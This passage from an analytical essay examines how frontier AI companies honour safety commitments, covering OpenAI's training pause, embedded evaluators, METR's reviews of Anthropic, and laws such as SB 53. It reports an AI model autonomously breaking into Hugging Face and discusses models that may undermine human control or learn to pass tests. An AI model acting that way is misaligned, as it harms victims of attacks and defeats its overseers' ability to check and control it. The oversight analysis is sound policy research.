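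The size of the sacrifice explains part of the pattern. Anthropic adopted safeguards it could manage and withdrew a pledge that might have put it behind its competitors. OpenAI accepted a delay of weeks, a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause. But this can't explain why Google was late with a document while OpenAI stopped expensive training runs. Those two cases go against the earlier prediction that companies will keep promises to publish more reliably than promises to delay, though they aren't enough to refute it.

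A clear trigger may have helped OpenAI's safety staff, because a working break-in is hard to dispute, while people can argue for months about whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic treated uncertainty differently as the stakes rose. In 2025, when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards. In February 2026, it found the research threshold increasingly hard to rule out but decided that the model had not crossed it. The evidence may have been weaker the second time, but outsiders cannot easily tell because the threshold is ambiguous.

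Visibility does not seem to have been enough to secure compliance. Anyone could see that Google's report was missing, yet the company still took three weeks to publish it. OpenAI, by contrast, paused even though the public could not have seen a breach.

All three companies could revise or reinterpret their own rules, so this power can't explain why they behaved differently. But it did affect the form non-compliance took. Anthropic rewrote its pledge and Google relied on a narrow reading of what counted as a release, so neither openly admitted a breach. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have used its escape clause, perhaps because rewriting the whole policy is just as easy and doesn't require accusing a rival of recklessness.

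### Framework, accident or public pressure

The August 2026 pause is the most encouraging case, but the framework was only one of several possible causes. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) linked the pause to the break-in, while Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* gave both the break-in and the Astra results as causes. OpenAI itself mentioned both when explaining the slowdown on 18 August, but on 1 September it described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. It gave no exact dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the pause began before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical.

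Companies were also under political pressure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) noted recent security breaches involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An article on the website of US Representative Lieu's office described calls for new legislation after these incidents, including an AI Kill Switch Act. The prospect of legislation gives a company good reason to show restraint, whether or not it has a safety framework.

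Comparing Astra with OpenAI's other models helps a little to separate the framework's effect from that of the break-in. After the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring of reinforcement learning and of tests involving tools for all models at least as capable as Sol. From 7 August, the day it announced that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The break-in can explain the general rule but not the stricter treatment of Astra, so the framework probably contributed to the latter. Even so, a sensible company might have taken extra care with a model that was unusually good at hacking, even without a written policy.

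To separate these causes, researchers would need cases where a model crossed a threshold without an accident or public alarm, and cases where a company without a framework had an accident. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards come closest to the first kind, but they are a single case at a company whose founders were already worried about AI safety. There are so few examples that almost any explanation will fit some of them.

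The known cases are also a biased sample, because most of the evidence comes from what companies chose to announce. If a company quietly picked easier tests so that its model stayed below a threshold, it would not need to pause or revise its commitment, and there would probably be no case history to report.

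## Outside inspection and legal duties at AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises, which could give the public information from someone other than the companies themselves. California and the European Union can now fine companies over some promises that used to be voluntary.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei called on every leading AI company to give outsiders "employee-like access" to check whether the company was following its own safety practices and commitments. He compared these embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive such access. The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools,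 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what METR publishes.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access was narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access".

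| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's models and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine human control | OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed in advance | Agreed in advance, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
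| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Two public reports | A public report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI also controls much of what evaluators can publish from conversations. Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo evaluator that a team skipped a test to meet a deadline. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also makes unwritten practices harder to report.

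NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

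The ban on publishing results about internal models is another serious limit. The July break-in at Hugging Face began with an internal test, so a model can cause harm before any release. Transluce will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public. But it will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. That gives OpenAI a reason to refuse only with good cause, much as doctors in the antibiotic trial knew that an empty justification box would show up in the patient's record.

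METR will set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though useful. Transluce takes no payment from the company it assesses, and METR takes none from Anthropic, though both receive free computing.

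It is too early to judge OpenAI's programme, because Transluce's six weeks have only just begun and Apollo's four months will run into 2027. An earlier METR test of OpenAI's internal monitoring is mildly encouraging, because the testers found gaps and OpenAI then widened the monitoring's coverage.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has a longer record at Anthropic, where it has reviewed sections of both of the company's Risk Reports. METR (2026) published its first review of the section on automated research in May. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the risk that models act against the company's wishes. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered automated research again.

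| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view of the conclusion | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Catastrophic risk from automated research was very low | Agreed | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| October | Risk from misaligned models was low | Agreed, as a best guess | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November | Risk from automated research was low | Agreed | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

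The May review found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, so the review seems to have had at least some effect on what the company published.

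Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had seen only the internal version of the report, agreed with its conclusion mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

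METR had far more information in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on tests, computing power and staffing. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took roughly half a person-year.

The most important discrepancy concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report said AI was making the work significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2. The private version said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the company might plausibly have exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report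 that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement was therefore defensible but misleading. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The distinction mattered because the threshold in Anthropic's policy included a doubling in the speed of progress.

METR's own estimate was no more precise. On Anthropic's main measure of model ability, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team judged that the true figure was about 2, partly because of evidence that isn't public. Given this uncertainty, nobody could have shown whether the company was above or below a threshold of exactly 2.

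METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This concern is legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the race that worries both organisations. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that they made the work harder to check.

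Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The review may have prompted the announcement, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and had legal reasons to be frank with investors.

The three reviews partly support the prediction that inspectors will find a company's practice weaker than its reports describe. METR accepted every overall conclusion but found the arguments weaker than Anthropic had presented them, and in two cases the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version. However, all three reviews concern one company and come from one evaluator. They also mostly assess Anthropic's claims about risk rather than whether staff carried out each safety procedure.

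Companies sometimes report their own failures. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised a past risk rating for the worse. Anthropic could not disclose the gap earlier because it had not noticed it. Inspectors who look for such problems may therefore be useful even at a company that is trying to be honest.

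### What inspectors lack

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

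The November review counts somewhat against the first objection, because METR published an unwelcome finding while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) and reports from other outlets covered the finding. The objection about authority is harder to answer. The law requires banks to accept examiners, whereas an AI company could end the arrangement or decline to renew it. Doing either publicly would be embarrassing, so the access is probably fairly secure as long as people are paying attention.

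Bank examiners also have established standards to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is not yet developed enough to support talk of "auditing" AI companies. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and training may simply have taught a model to do well on the available tests. Cotra concludes that evidence about risk should be public so that researchers can develop standards together. Redactions make that difficult, even when the inspector is honest and reaches the right conclusion.

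Nobody has to act on what an inspector finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), said that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as agreed ways of measuring risk and a duty to fix faults, and that evaluation could otherwise become "a checkbox exercise". Her concern is realistic, because many published evaluations have drawn no documented response from companies.

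### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A developer can change its framework, but must publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

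The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office and may not punish employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers. The attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A company that broke its published safety framework used to risk embarrassment at most. In California, doing so is now also illegal under SB 53, but the company still writes the framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic responded to the law by creating a second document, its "frontier compliance framework". Calvin considers it weaker than the company's main policy and says it contains no binding provisions on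 the use of models inside the company. Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility and noted that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

Both accounts may be true. Most lawyers would advise a company not to make every ambitious goal legally enforceable, and a company that had to do so might set fewer goals. Still, keeping ambitious goals unenforceable is what one would expect if legal penalties make promises vaguer, and the law may therefore not cover the most demanding promises. Anthropic changed its voluntary policy when it withdrew its pledge to pause, so the withdrawal was probably not a matter for the attorney general.

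The best-known accusation so far also depended on wording. In February 2026 The Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as a high risk for hacking. The group said that, because of this rating, OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop the model acting against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Ambiguous rules are harder to enforce, so a company that writes its own rules has little reason to make them clear.

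A class action over the Hugging Face break-in also cites SB 53, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The main claim rests on California's law against computer hacking, and the plaintiffs use SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its AI acted autonomously. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. The law may still be useful, since the American law on reporting clinical trials seems to have improved reporting before anyone had paid a fine.

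The size of the fine is a bigger weakness. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, and the leading AI companies earn far more. In the earlier hypothetical example, the expected penalty would have to exceed $700 million to change a company's decision about whether to halt a model for three months. A $1 million fine would make almost no difference, though the bad publicity and private lawsuits that might follow could cost much more. SB 53 is more likely to get companies to publish documents and report incidents, which is inexpensive, than to make them hold back a valuable model.

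### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to California's law, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027, so it has no results yet.

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most capable models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework for their most capable models and give it to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.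 Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act requires.

The Act still applies to Meta, even though it refused to sign the code. Companies that signed can use the code as evidence that they comply, while those that didn't have to show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Suppose that breaking the promise in the invented example also broke the Act. The company would then halt its model if it thought the chance of paying the full fine was above about 47%.

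This is the strongest of the three laws as written, but the Commission has had its powers for only four months, and nobody knows whether it would impose a fine that large or how it would interpret a vague framework. Signing is also weak evidence of a company's goodwill, because the companies had to obey the Act anyway and signing made that easier.

### Promises without enforcement

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, to give the staff in charge enough authority, and to use independent auditors or evaluators. They also agreed that a board-level committee at each company would review reports on the company's internal controls.

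The White House announced no means of enforcement. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball noted that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with AI misuse, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission sues companies over deceptive claims to consumers, so it would be a natural choice for enforcing public promises.

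Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators weeks before they signed the Joint Commitment, so OpenAI's evaluators don't show that the agreement changed behaviour, although OpenAI has presented them as a way of honouring it. The other four signers are a better test. If they bring in independent evaluators over the next year and companies that didn't sign do not, the agreement may deserve some credit, though the companies that signed may have been more likely to do so anyway.

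The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed it. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promise on testing is too vague for anyone to measure adherence, as with vaguely worded medical advice. The promise to share alerts is more concrete, and a future incident will show whether the signatories keep it.

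### The case for flexible self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation can point out that AI changes faster than legislation. Anthropic's best tests of automated research stopped being informative within months because its models did too well on them, and a law that named those tests would already be out of date. The companies also hold much of the technical knowledge. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) writes that governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the White House agreement as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions unanswered.

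Voluntary action can also be quick. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access about a month after promising it, and no law required Anthropic or OpenAI to give evaluators access. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that a safety practice is feasible and so raises the standard expected of its rivals. Altman's pledge, made in response to Anthropic's, is a good example of this strategy working.

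Within two months, OpenAI had turned the pledge into a set of narrower pilots, and it faced no penalty for doing so. Critics such as Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argue that only legal liability and regulation can change a race whose harms fall on the public. The record of industry codes without penalties mostly supports this view. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, the people with the most technical knowledge did not make the decision.

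AI changes quickly, which is a good reason not to write particular tests or thresholds into law. It is a much weaker reason to let companies decide whether inspectors may enter or whether a public report must match the private one, because those duties don't go out of date when a new model appears. SB 53 partly follows this division. It lets companies choose their methods and requires them to be honest about them, but it doesn't require embedded evaluators. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require them. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, so Anthropic and OpenAI could still withdraw the access they had granted.
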